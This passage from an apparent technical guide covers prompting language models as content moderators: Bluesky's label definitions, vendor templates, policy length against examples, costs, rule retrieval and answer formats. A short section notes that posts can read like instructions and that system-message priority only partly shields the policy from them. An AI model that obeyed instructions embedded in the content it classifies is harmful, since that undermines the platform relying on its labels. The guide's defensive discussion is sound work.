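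The self-harm list includes scars from self-inflicted cuts. The photograph captioned "two years today since I last hurt myself" is probably safe under the short definition, which concerns posts that promote self-harm, but the picture itself matches an item on the list in the detailed definition. The prompt therefore has, to some extent, the same flaw as the classifier, which was replaced partly because it ignored captions.

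The prompt addresses recovery in its guidelines, separately from the self-harm definition. The guidelines welcome personal recovery experiences "when appropriately labeled", which may protect the post from removal but not from the self-harm label. Two of the four policy versions omit the guidelines. A platform that wants recovery posts to go unlabelled should state directly beneath the self-harm definition that the label does not apply to them.

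Exceptions can greatly change what a label covers. The short definition of "rude" covers "rude or impolite content, including crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". The detailed definition keeps this wording and adds two exceptions. The first allows harsh criticism or disagreement that has substance and is not intended as an attack. The second allows crude language that expresses exasperation, excitement or exaggeration without attacking a specific person or group, such as crude language about a situation or an object.

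Suppose someone posts: "Forty minutes stuck outside Leeds again. This train is a piece of crap." The language is crude and has no constructive purpose, so the post is S8 (rude) under the short definition. Under the detailed definition it is S0, because the writer is exasperated with a train. If the post continues "and the guard is a useless moron", it attacks a specific person and is rude under both definitions. "This railway is run by morons" is harder to label. The managers may count as a group, or the phrase may just be a figure of speech, and even the detailed definition doesn't make clear which reading applies.

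The annotators also counted strong language without a target as safe, which matches the second exception for "rude". A model that followed the short version and flagged the post about the train would therefore have lost a point.

Adding this detail is one of the few prompt choices that Majumdar and colleagues tested, and it generally reduced flagging and raised F1. But they added it all at once, mostly as scope lists for the image labels and exceptions for rude, intolerant and threatening posts, so we can't tell from the comparison which kind of text was responsible. The exceptions probably did more to reduce over-flagging, because an exception can only narrow a label, while a scope list can also widen it.

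### Safe posts, leftover posts and posts that fit two labels

Without a "safe" label, a prompt would offer no correct answer for almost all ordinary posts. The model would have to give a harmless post a violation label or reply with a word that is not on the list. The Bluesky prompt includes a safe label, S0, but defines it circularly as a post that "does not need to be moderated". The only information about acceptable posts is therefore in the guidelines and the exceptions under other labels.

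S10, "other-unsafe", covers posts that violate the policy but fit none of the nine Bluesky labels. For example, the guidelines forbid publishing a stranger's home address, but doing so is neither rude nor intolerant, and it isn't necessarily a threat. Without S10, the model would have to call such a post safe or give it a label that doesn't fit.

The opposite danger is that the model applies a vague label to anything faintly unpleasant. Majumdar and colleagues tell the model to use their vague label, S10, only as a last resort, and to prefer any other harm label that "generally fits". This keeps the specific labels in use, but the model may apply them to content they don't quite fit.

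S10 also depends on the rest of the prompt. In the versions without community guidelines, the nine definitions are the whole policy, so a label for posts that violate the policy in some other way refers to nothing. The model then has to rely on whatever notion of unsafe content it learned in training. The annotators called a post unsafe only if it met one of Bluesky's own definitions, so a model that correctly gave S10 to the home address probably lost a point in the scoring. In live use, the S10 posts are worth reading regularly. If many of them are scams, the platform probably needs a label for scams.

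Many posts fit more than one category. A crudely worded racist threat is rude, intolerant and threatening. An artistic nude matches items in the scope lists for both porn and nudity, and only a judgement about sexual intent separates the two. The Bluesky prompt requires the single best match and gives no order of priority, although the human annotators could assign several categories to a post.

How much it matters if the model confuses two labels depends on what the platform does with each. If the platform puts the same warning over a picture for both labels, confusing them does little harm. But if it sends threats to a human reviewer and only gives rude posts a warning, labelling a threat "rude" is a serious error. In that case, the platform can rank the labels by severity and instruct the model to choose the most serious one that applies, or it can allow several labels in the answer.

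Every policy version of the Bluesky prompt includes S0, S10 and the one-label rule, so the study has no figures for a prompt without them. The case for including them is therefore based on reasoning.

### What the model makers advise

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying text. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company trained them to reason from whatever policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's *Cookbook*, a collection of guides for developers, lists a user guide for the models from the same month. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a tutorial that cites the guide, recommends a policy prompt with four sections:

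- an instruction, which sets the task and the form of the answer
- definitions of the key terms
- criteria, with one list of what violates the policy and another of what is safe
- four to six short examples of borderline posts, some violating and some safe

LM Studio, which worked with OpenAI on the release, gives a similar template in *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It has room for five kinds of violation, five kinds of acceptable content and two examples of each verdict. The Bluesky prompt differs most in having no list of acceptable content. Someone revising the "rude" definition to follow the template would move exasperation at trains out of a note and into a list headed "safe".

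The tutorial also warns against soft qualifiers such as "generally" and "usually". The reason isn't hard to see. If a policy forbids something "usually", the model has to guess which cases are the unusual ones, and the policy's writers could have named them. (By this standard, the phrase "generally fits" in the Bluesky prompt's rule for S10 needs another look.)

AWS's *Content moderation*, which gives advice for Amazon's Nova models, recommends clear policy definitions and uses the code C0 for posts without a violation. But the policy in its worked example only lists twelve category names, without defining them. The example classifies instructions for a homemade bomb under the category for weapons of mass destruction. A model given only the names could just as well choose "Violent Crimes", and the fuller definitions elsewhere on the page don't rule that out either.

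Google Cloud's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* recommends writing exceptions into the prompt, for example for humour, but its sample prompt for moderators has none. The sample defines nine harm types in one line each. Its definition of "Illicit" covers any post that mentions alcohol, firearms or tobacco, among other things, so a model that applied it literally would flag a wine review. The sample is presumably meant to show a format, but developers may copy its definitions too.

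| | *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for a harmless post | 0 | "No" and C0 | "no" |
| Examples in the prompt | 4–6 | One in the structured sample, more if useful | None in the moderation sample |
| If the case is unclear | Send it to a person | No rule | No rule in the moderation sample |
| Temperature | Not specified | 0.7 | 0 |

A different Google Cloud sample prompt, for a filter that checks what users send to an AI agent, ends with an instruction to answer "safe" if unsure. A moderator could borrow this rule, but if the model is unsure about 30 posts, 10 of which are violations, calling them all safe avoids 20 wrongful flags and misses 10 violations. That may be acceptable for rudeness, but for threats a platform might prefer to flag the uncertain posts. The third answer suggested in the tutorial, "escalate", avoids choosing between the two errors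 but creates work for human reviewers. It resembles the "underdetermined" label that Lu and colleagues gave their experts.

Google Cloud advises turning off Gemini's built-in safety filters, a step the other two don't mention. Moderation software sends harmful material to the model on purpose, and if a filter blocks the request, the post gets no label. However, Google says not to use Gemini to detect child sexual abuse imagery and points to separate tools, even though the sample prompt lists such material as a category.

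Almost none of this advice is backed by published tests. AWS and Google Cloud give no results for their sample prompts, and their advice on temperature conflicts. Majumdar and colleagues do the same as Google Cloud but didn't compare it with a higher temperature. The best advice may be Google Cloud's, which is to measure precision and recall on both harmless and unsafe posts and to keep revising the prompt, since a platform can use this to check all the other recommendations.

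### Where to put the policy

The Bluesky prompt puts only the role and task in the system message. The policy goes in the user message, directly above the post. With gpt-oss-safeguard, developers often use the policy as the system message. The library any-guardrail does this, according to its documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, and appends a short instruction about the form of the verdict. AWS puts everything in the user message, including the role. The tutorial's template for gpt-oss-safeguard places the post below the policy in the same text, so practice varies even for a single model.

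The placement of the policy may matter because some developers train their models to give the system message priority. Microsoft's *Safety system messages* defines a system message as "high-priority instructions and context". OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard on conflicting messages so that it would follow the system message over the developer message (a separate slot for the instructions of whoever builds the application) and the developer message over the user message. A post can read like an instruction, and this training favours the policy over the post when the policy is in the system message and the post is in the user message, but the ranking doesn't help the model tell them apart when both are in the user message.

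This protection is partial, though. In one of OpenAI's tests of such conflicts, the smaller safeguard model followed the system message only 51 percent of the time.

Majumdar and colleagues use the same arrangement in all their policy versions, and OpenAI's report doesn't compare positions, so neither shows how much the policy's placement affects accuracy on ordinary posts. A platform can easily test this on its own model by moving the policy from one message to the other, rerunning the test posts and counting the labels that change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it makes sense to start with the separation of roles that the model was trained on. According to its model card, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model does not work correctly without its own message format.

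### One prompt for all policies, or one call for each

The Bluesky prompt presents every label at once. The templates for gpt-oss-safeguard instead suggest a separate prompt for each policy, with 1 or 0 as the answer. Such a policy can be as short as the sample in Triton AI's *Safety and security*, documentation from the University of California San Diego, which has a single rule against asking for credentials or secret keys. OpenAI has also published ready-made policy prompts for protecting teenagers, covering subjects such as graphic violence and dangerous challenges. A platform that adopts several such policies has to decide whether to combine them.

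OpenAI tested how well models classify a text when given several policies at once. It counted an answer as correct only if the model's verdicts matched the reference labels on every policy.

| Model | Correct on every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal to OpenAI) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (without safeguard training) | 32.5% |
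| gpt-oss-20b (without safeguard training) | 32.1% |

The last two are the general-purpose models from which OpenAI made the safeguard models. Training them to apply written policies raised the larger model's score by 14 percentage points and the smaller one's by 11 or 12. Before that training, the two models scored almost the same despite their difference in size. The trained 20b model did about as well as gpt-5-thinking, which surprised OpenAI.

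The scores look low partly because the model gets credit only when it judges every policy correctly. If it judges each policy correctly 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five of five policies right only 59 percent of the time, and all ten of ten 35 percent. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. A score of 46.3 percent would correspond to about 86 percent accuracy per policy with five policies, and about 93 percent with ten. These per-policy figures would be lower if errors cluster on difficult texts, as they probably do.

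More importantly, the test doesn't compare the combined prompt with one policy per call. The low scores may come from having several policies in the prompt, or just from having to get every one of several decisions right, which would also be a difficulty with separate calls. So the result is a good reason to check each policy's accuracy in a combined prompt, but it isn't evidence that splitting the prompt would help.

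Giving each category its own call makes the policy easier to maintain. An edit to the self-harm rules can't change any decision about nudity, because the nudity prompt stays the same. In a combined prompt, any edit might affect any label, so the team has to retest them all. Separate calls can also return several violations for one post without special instructions.

Making several calls per post costs the platform more, and each call is another chance to flag a harmless post. If ten calls each wrongly flag 2 percent of safe posts, and their errors are independent, about 18 percent of safe posts will be flagged by at least one call. Real errors overlap, which lowers the total, but it can't fall below the highest rate for any single call.

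Majumdar and colleagues made ten calls per post to Shieldstral, a small model specialised in safety. In each call, they included the whole policy and asked about one harm label. The post received the highest-scoring label if its score reached the threshold. Shieldstral flagged 34 percent of the random posts, far more than any plausible share of violations. The ten calls may have contributed, but the researchers didn't test the model with a single call, and a model of that size could have over-flagged anyway.

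A compromise is to group the labels. In their experiments with example posts, Majumdar and colleagues made three calls to the open-weight models, one for sexual material, one for graphic media and self-harm, and one for rude, intolerant and threatening posts. They split the labels because the examples for all of them would not fit into the models' context or the available memory, and they don't claim that the split improved the decisions. Still, the grouping is sensible, because the labels most easily confused with each other, such as porn and nudity or rudeness and threats, stay in the same call, where the model can compare their definitions. If two calls returned different violations, the program that combined the answers chose the post's label by a fixed order of severity, a rule that the single prompt lacks.

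## Choosing how much policy and how many examples to include

A policy prompt can be short or very long. Bluesky's label definitions total 242 words, while Meta's rules total 26,298. A longer policy can settle more cases, but it costs more to process and gives the model more rules to misapply. An operator can also replace most of the rules with examples of past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues tested both approaches on ModerationBench with twelve general-purpose models, ten of them open-weight.

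### Four lengths of the same policy

All four versions of their written policy contain the label definitions. They differ in what comes on top:

| Version | Added text | Words of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | None | 242 |
| With reasons | Bluesky's community guidelines | 1,816 |
| With details | Scope lists and exceptions under the labels | 1,440 |
| Full policy | Both | 3,014 |

Majumdar and colleagues treat the community guidelines as the reasons for the policy, but much of the guidelines' text forbids particular things, such as spam or publishing someone's address. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of rules more than it compares rules with explanations.

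With the definitions alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved flagging, with a reduction in every model, and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. The guidelines lowered flagging in most models, but not in Gemma 3 or Mistral, and improved F1 most clearly in the Qwen family. Some models flagged slightly more with the full policy than with the details alone.

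Bare definitions over-flag because they leave out exceptions that a person would supply without being told. For example, the short definition of a threat covers anything that promotes violence or harm towards others, and a literal reader could apply it to the post "If my sister eats my leftovers again I will murder her". The detailed version adds that hyperbole and dark humour without threatening intent should not be flagged. A model given only the eleven short definitions has little besides the word "murder" on which to base its decision.

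The details probably reduced recall somewhat. Suppose a model flags 76 random posts, 16 of them correctly, and then flags half as many without losing any of the 16. Its F1 would rise from 0.32 to 0.52, an increase of more than 60 percent. The largest F1 rise in the study was 25 percent. If that is a relative figure, as the wording suggests, models that flagged half as many posts must also have stopped flagging some real violations.

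A likely reason for the guidelines' uneven effect is that they both narrow and widen the policy. They protect journalism and satire, which should reduce flagging. But they also forbid scams, copyright infringement and impersonation, none of which has its own label, so a model that follows them may choose "other-unsafe" more often. As noted earlier, the scoring probably counted such flags as mistakes.

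The models' explanations of their decisions also suggest that much of the policy goes unused. Majumdar and colleagues divided the full policy into 177 rules and asked the models to quote the passages behind each decision on the moderated posts. Gemma 4 never cited 50 percent of the rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 48 percent. Both regularly cited the definitions and many of the details, but only a handful of the guidelines. The never-cited rules are a sensible place to look for text to cut, although a passage that a model quotes after deciding may not be what caused the decision, and a rule about animal fighting can be worth having even if no post in the sample needed it.

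### Who wrote the detailed rules

Claude Sonnet drafted the scope lists in this experiment from Hive's documentation. For rude, intolerant and threatening posts, which Hive doesn't handle, the researchers added phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. The result therefore shows that including a plausible reconstruction of Bluesky's missing rules works better than leaving them out. The rules that Bluesky's moderators actually use might work better still, since they presumably settle disputes that Hive's engineers never had.

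Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, give some idea of how large that difference could be. They built a system that starts from a one-sentence definition, searches the web and drafts a policy. On an advertising company's own test set, GPT-4o judged whether adverts broke the rules in four areas. The researchers swapped one section of the company's policy at a time, leaving the rest in place:

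| Text for the area being tested | F1, average of four areas | F1, misleading financial claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| One-sentence definition | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Rules drafted by a language model | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Rules written by the company's experts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The drafted rules improved on a bare definition by less than half as much as the experts' rules did. They did worst on financial claims, where the right answer depends on the company's own standards for disclaimers, which a web search can't find. On exploitative imagery, they scored within about 0.01 of the experts' rules.

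Rules that the system drafts also need human review. One of its rules for sexual content lists fewer first-person pronouns as typical of such messages, an idea it took from a student newspaper's article about sex offenders. Another classes idioms like "kill two birds with one stone" as contributing to desensitisation to violence, so a model that applied it would flag many ordinary office emails. The Bluesky prompt has a milder form of the same problem, since it counts women in sports bras as sexual content.

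### Results with the full policy

Majumdar and colleagues give exact scores for four models with the full policy, but they show the scores for the shorter versions only in charts. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra are closed models from Google and OpenAI, and Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 are open-weight. The last column of the table is approximate because it is calculated from precision and recall.

| Posts | Moderator | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flagged |
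|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 2.9% |
| | Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 3.8% |
| | Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 3.4% |
| | GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 4.6% |
| | Bluesky | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.3% |
| Near-moderated | Gemini 3.5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 38% |
| | Gemma 4 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 41% |
| | Qwen 3.5 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 40% |
| | GPT-5.6 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 41% |
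| | Bluesky | – | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Moderated | Gemini 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 92% |
| | Gemma 4 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 93% |
| | Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 91% |
| | GPT-5.6 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 94% |
| | Bluesky | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 100% |

None of the four models flagged any of the safe posts from organisations' accounts.

All four models beat Bluesky's system by a wide margin on the random posts, which are the fairest comparison. Bluesky's system flagged only three of the 24 violations, with no false positives. Its zeros on the near-moderated posts mean little, because the researchers chose those posts for having no Bluesky label.

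The moderated posts are nearly useless for choosing between prompts because about five in six are unsafe. A program that flagged every post would get an F1 of 0.91, the same as Bluesky's, and the models do only slightly better at 0.92. The imbalance also explains why F1 on this subset barely changed when the researchers added or removed policy text.

On the same moderated subset, however, the models over-flagged. From the precision and recall figures, they wrongly flagged between two-thirds and three-quarters of the posts that the annotators had called safe, compared with 12 to 18 percent of the safe posts in the near-moderated subset and 1 to 3 percent in the random one. The safe posts in the moderated subset are hard cases by design, since Bluesky flagged all of them too. Even so, the models had the full policy and clearly did not apply the same threshold for flagging as these annotators.

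A flagging rate close to the human one is also limited evidence of accuracy, because a model can flag about as many posts as people do and still be wrong about many of them. Gemini flagged 2.9 percent of random posts and the annotators flagged 2.4 percent, but 13 of Gemini's 29 flags were wrong and it missed eight violations.

### Examples in place of rules

In the other half of the experiment, the prompt contained the definitions and a set of labelled posts, without the guidelines or the details. Each of the nine violation labels came with ten posts to which Bluesky had given that label. Ten safe posts came from the organisations' accounts. None of these posts was in the test set. Majumdar and colleagues chose them in three ways:

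- random: any ten posts with the label
- prototypical: the ten posts closest to the label's average embedding, which makes them the most typical ones
- contextual: the ten posts with the label that most resemble the post under review, chosen afresh for every post

Prototypical examples worked best for most models. Here is how they compare with the full policy on random posts, as counts recovered from the published scores:

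| | Violations caught, of 24 | Safe posts wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, full policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, full policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6, full policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6, examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |

Majumdar and colleagues describe the best results of the two approaches as comparable, and for Gemini they are. For the other two models, the approaches produce similar F1 scores but quite different behaviour. With examples, Gemma caught six more violations and wrongly flagged 26 more harmless posts. That may be a good trade if a person checks every flag before anything happens, but it probably isn't if the software hides posts automatically.

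The three grouped calls described earlier may explain part of Gemma's shift, because they gave each harmless post three chances to be flagged instead of one. They are unlikely to be the whole cause, because GPT-5.6 shifted in the same direction and, like the other closed models, needed only one call.

Most other open-weight models performed badly with examples. Qwen 3.5 flagged 3.4 percent of random posts with the full policy and 21.8 percent with prototypical examples. At the higher rate, its F1 could not have been above 0.20 even if it had caught every violation.

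The way examples were chosen made a large difference to how often models flagged safe posts. The ten models in this half of the study wrongly flagged 13.6 percent of safe random posts with prototypical examples, 17.2 percent with random ones and 28.7 percent with contextual ones. Gemma 3 flagged more than half of all random posts with contextual examples. Llama 4 flagged 31 percent of the posts from news organisations, governments and similar sources. Gemini was again the exception, flagging less than 6 percent of random posts with every kind of example.

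Of the 5,707 wrongful flags on random posts, 2,470 (43 percent) carried the label "rude". The number of wrongful "rude" flags rose from 523 with prototypical examples to 1,247 with contextual ones, but wrongful flags of all kinds also roughly doubled. The published rates imply that the "rude" share rose from about 40 percent to 45 percent, although Majumdar and colleagues write that it grows sharply. Similar examples made the models over-flag nearly every category, including sexual material, where Gemma 3's wrongful flags rose from 30 to 176.

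### Why similar examples made things worse

Similar cases should be the most useful examples, just as lawyers look for the precedent closest to their case rather than a typical one. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that contextual examples led the models to match superficial words and visual cues instead of judging whether the category applied. That may well be true, but the way they picked the examples would also mislead a careful reader.

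Suppose someone posts "this referee is an absolute clown" and the annotators label it safe. The software retrieves the ten most similar posts labelled rude, the ten most similar labelled intolerant and the ten most similar labelled as threats. Many of these thirty violations will be angry posts about sport. The ten safe examples come only from organisations' accounts, so the closest match might be a ministry's announcement about funding for football pitches. Because every example that resembles the new post is a violation, the model might conclude, as a person could from the same evidence, that Bluesky doesn't allow jokes about referees.

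Bluesky's labels are also a problem, because the annotators disagreed with about one in six of them, and the "rude" labels seem to be among the least reliable. A search for posts similar to a harmless joke will tend to return harmless jokes that Bluesky mislabelled. Such mistakes are presumably rarer among prototypical examples, which sit near the centre of their category.

All three kinds of example set also contained far more violations than safe posts. A closed model received 90 violations and ten safe posts, roughly the reverse of real traffic. The proportion was the same for every selection method, so it can't explain why contextual examples did worst, but it may help explain why most models flagged too many posts with all three kinds.

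If the one-sided selection and the bad labels are the cause, similar examples should help once both are fixed. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) came close to testing this in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, though their experiment had a different purpose. They evaluated two systems, Jev and Laya, which read instructions in ordinary language but return a choice or a probability directly instead of generating text. They ran both on ModerationBench, replacing each image with a written description. With each post, they included its five nearest neighbours from the rest of the benchmark, chosen regardless of label and shown with the human annotators' labels.

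With these neighbours, Jev's F1 rose from 73.2 to 79.1 percent and its accuracy from 84.0 to 86.7 percent. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe post above a random safe one, rose from 0.89 to 0.94. Laya started much weaker, but its AUROC also rose, from 0.52 to 0.66. So similar examples don't always hurt, even on the same posts.

These gains may overstate how well the method works. Mazzoni and Failla pooled all four subsets, and the neighbours of a press release are likely to be other press releases, all of them safe. Some of the benefit could come from recognising which subset a post belongs to, a cue no live system could use. The models also differ from those of Majumdar and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection method. On a collection of offensive tweets, the same kind of neighbours lowered Jev's F1 from 66.1 to 63.3 when it had to choose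 a label, but raised it from 62.3 to 64.6 when it gave a probability.

A test of Facebook's hate-speech policy has stronger results. Jev had to name which of 41 rules a sentence broke, or say that it broke none. It was right 29.4 percent of the time with the written rules alone and 51.6 percent with the rules plus five similar cases that had already been decided. It did about as well with the cases alone (52.5 percent), even when the researchers replaced the names of the rules with meaningless codes. However, for sentences that did break a rule, Jev was best at naming the right one when it had both the rules and the cases, at 54 percent against 41 percent with the coded cases alone.

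Correct labels and a fair mix don't guarantee that examples will help. On a text benchmark from OpenAI, Wu and colleagues gave two small models three unsafe and three safe examples, picked at random and labelled by people. The average F1 was lower than with a one-sentence definition, at 0.71 against 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.74 against 0.81 for Qwen 2.5 7B. With the Qwen model, F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.65 on violence and from 0.67 to 0.55 on harassment. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But six random posts are probably too few to show where harassment begins, and a model may infer patterns from them that aren't there. Examples seem most likely to help if they are similar to the case being judged, correctly labelled, and include both safe and unsafe posts.

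### What the extra text and images cost

Written policy is cheap. Gemma 4 processed about 61 posts with text and an image per minute when its prompt had only the definitions, and about 49 with the full policy. With prototypical examples it managed around ten. These were the charges for labelling the whole benchmark of nearly 4,000 posts with the closed models:

| Prompt | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
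| Definitions only | $26 | $17 |
| With reasons | $45 | $18 |
| With details | $48 | $40 |
| Full policy | $41 | $63 |
| Random examples | $158 | $819 |
| Prototypical examples | $113 | $2,001 |
| Contextual examples | $494 | $2,553 |

Gemini's bill was lower with the full policy than with either half of it, because the model reasoned for less time before answering. A longer prompt can evidently save money if it settles questions that the model would otherwise work through on its own. (This didn't happen with GPT-5.6.)

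Examples add time and expense here mainly because they contain images. With a fixed set of examples, the server can process the opening of the prompt once and reuse the result (prefix caching). Contextual examples change with every post, so the server can't do this, and Gemma 4 took 14.7 seconds per post with them, compared with 0.95 seconds with the full policy. For GPT-5.6, prototypical examples cost 32 times as much as the full policy and improved F1 by 0.01, a difference too small to establish with 24 unsafe posts.

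Gemini also refused more requests when the prompt included examples, up to 11.4 percent on the moderated posts, against at most 0.7 percent with written policy. Google's filter blocked those prompts before they reached the model, probably because they contained dozens of pornographic and violent pictures. This leaves the platform without a label for the posts that most need one.

### Policies as long as Meta's

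Bluesky's full policy is short by industry standards, and nobody seems to have published a test of a prompt containing Meta's full 26,298-word policy. Majumdar and colleagues give no results for their prompt based on Meta's rules. Meta's policy in English is roughly 35,000 tokens, which current models can accept. However, Palla and colleagues' experiments with added policy text, covered in the section on stability, give some reason to doubt that models apply every rule in such a long text equally well.

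The nearest evidence is from a live safety filter at a Chinese company. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, took 1,500 cases from it, each of which a model had to place in a three-level scheme with 94 categories at the finest level. Every prompt contained the scheme. The researchers also had 105,000 short rules, extracted automatically from about 300,000 labelled cases. Each rule states when it applies, what mistake models usually make and what the right decision is. They tried several ways of getting these rules into the prompt:

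| Added to the prompt | Exact category correct | Harmless cases flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% | 6.4% | 0.29 |
| Random rules | 57.0% | 4.4% | 0.29 |
| Fixed block of 50 rules | 63.1% | – | 0.41 |
| Compact summary | 69.4% | 5.2% | 0.30 |
| Ten rules retrieved for the case | 82.1% | 7.1% | 0.58 |

The prompt with the fixed block was 18,100 tokens long, about half the length of Meta's policy, and did worse than the summary. The prompt with retrieved rules was only 3,310 tokens long. Accuracy rose from 65.8 percent with one retrieved rule to 82.1 with ten, then fell to 79.2 with thirty. These figures are for a small Qwen3 model, but other models also did better with retrieved rules than with the summary. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 74.5 percent to 90.4, and models from DeepSeek and GLM gained 12 and 14 points.

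The study shows that relevance can matter much more than length, but it doesn't prove that long prompts confuse models. The fixed block held 50 of the 105,000 rules, so for most cases it was probably irrelevant as well as long, whereas a platform's complete policy would always include the rule that applies.

Almost all of the improvement was also in choosing the right category. The small model already recognised 95.7 percent of the harmful cases as harmful without any extra rules. Retrieval raised this to 98.8 percent, but also made the model wrongly flag slightly more harmless cases. Such a system could therefore be very useful to a platform that applies different penalties to 94 kinds of violation, but would add little if the platform only needs a safe-or-unsafe decision.

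*CHAIRO* (2026) uses an auxiliary model to derive a rule from similar past cases as each new post arrives. This combines the relevance of precedents with the brevity of rules, but no policy writer reads the rule before the system applies it.

### Where more text stops helping

Some mistakes persist however clearly the prompt rules them out. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, tested more than 20 models on 2,000 texts under four invented sets of rules, all of which allowed anything they didn't forbid. The rules for an esports chat, for instance, forbade insults about gender but not insults in general, so calling a player a moron was allowed. The models often failed to change their verdicts when the rules allowed content they were trained to treat as harmful. A committee of language models produced most of the reference labels, with people deciding the hardest cases, so the exact scores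 deserve some caution, but one would expect models trained to avoid offensive material to err in this direction.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found something similar with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves as a sign of pride or closeness. They added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt and tested models on 300 posts annotated by members of the communities concerned. The definitions changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. No system agreed reliably with the annotators, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The general-purpose models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, were old by the time the study appeared in November 2026, so newer ones may respond better to definitions.

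An exception has to be tested like any other part of the prompt. If the model keeps flagging posts that the policy plainly allows, a longer explanation may only improve how its reasons sound without changing the verdict. The operator can instead add a few correctly labelled examples of permitted posts, try another model, or use human review for that label.

### Deciding what to include

A platform without a set of carefully checked decisions should start with the definitions and detailed rules for each label. For Bluesky, these took about 1,400 words and brought most of the benefit. If the prompt flags too much, the platform can add an exception next to the label concerned, and if it misses violations, the platform can make the scope list more specific. It should test general guidelines separately. They are most likely to help if the platform first removes passages unrelated to any of its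 labels.

Examples are worth trying if people have checked them and they include harmless posts that look like violations; posts from ministries and newspapers are not enough. The search for similar cases should return the nearest ones regardless of label, since a quota for each violation hides the fact that most of a joke's neighbours are harmless. The detailed rules should stay in the prompt alongside the examples, as the test with Facebook's rules suggests, although Majumdar and colleagues had no room to try this. For image-heavy posts, a few text descriptions may work nearly as well as the pictures and would cost far less, but nobody has compared the two directly.

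For a policy with dozens of categories or one as long as Meta's, the better design is probably a short fixed core of definitions and the most important exceptions, plus rules retrieved for each post. Retrieval then needs its own test, because a model can't apply an exception that the search failed to find. Speed also depends on caching. In Sun and Zhang's measurements, the compact summary was faster than retrieval with prefix caching on (0.30 seconds against 0.58) but much slower with it off (4.90 against 1.49).

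How often the rules change also matters. Adding an exception to a written policy takes one edit, but old examples can keep contradicting it until someone relabels them. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CaseLaw*, using 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women from the Chinese platform RedNote. A policy change altered the correct label for a fifth of the posts. When a Qwen 3.5 model retrieved examples that still had their old labels, its precision on medium-risk posts fell from 65 to 48 percent. The researchers' own system, also called CaseLaw, labels a post by a vote among similar past cases, without asking a language model for a verdict. With updated case labels, its precision fell only from 85 to 80 percent.

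CaseLaw also far outperformed a prompt containing the written policy, but it needed a library of 40,000 expert-labelled cases, plus 100,000 annotated posts to train the model that prepares them for the search. This may be realistic for a platform that already employs moderators and records their decisions carefully. The researchers advise such a platform to balance the number of cases per label and leave out near-duplicates, because twenty copies of one mistaken decision would outweigh everything else.

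## Fixing the answer format

Software can act on a model's decision only if it can find the label in the reply. If the model replies "This isn't a threat (S9), just rude (S8)", a program that takes the first code it finds will record a threat. Even if the reply is only "S10" (scam), a program that checks whether it contains "S1" (porn) will find a match and record porn.

The common remedy is to request JSON, a text format in which each value follows the name of its field. Majumdar and colleagues end their Bluesky prompt with such a request. The model has to return exactly two fields, a label code and a confidence score from 1 to 5, with no other text:

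`{"PREDICTED_CATEGORY_ID": "S8", "CONFIDENCE_SCORE": 4}`

Models don't always follow instructions about answer format. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked ten open-weight models to join the last letters of eight names and return their reasoning and answer as two JSON fields. With only an instruction, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never produced a reply that the program could read as the required JSON. Those models are old, but Qwen3.5 27B, from 2026, succeeded only 82 percent of the time.

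Some of the failed replies contained a usable answer. The model had wrapped correct JSON in a Markdown code fence (a line of backticks above and below it) or had written out its working before the JSON. A parser can handle both cases by removing the fence and taking the last JSON object in the reply. This is simple to do, so it makes sense to try it before anything more elaborate.

### Blocking invalid answers

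Constrained decoding enforces the format instead of requesting it. Before the model chooses each token, software blocks every token that could not continue a valid answer, a step called masking. Palla and colleagues used constrained decoding to keep GPT-4o-mini within a fixed set of moderation categories when it classified 2,115 playlist requests.

The masking rule has two parts:

- a blocked token gets a probability of 0
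- an allowed token gets its old probability divided by Z, the total probability of all allowed tokens

The division makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model is about to label a crude post and only "S0" and "S8" are plausible labels:

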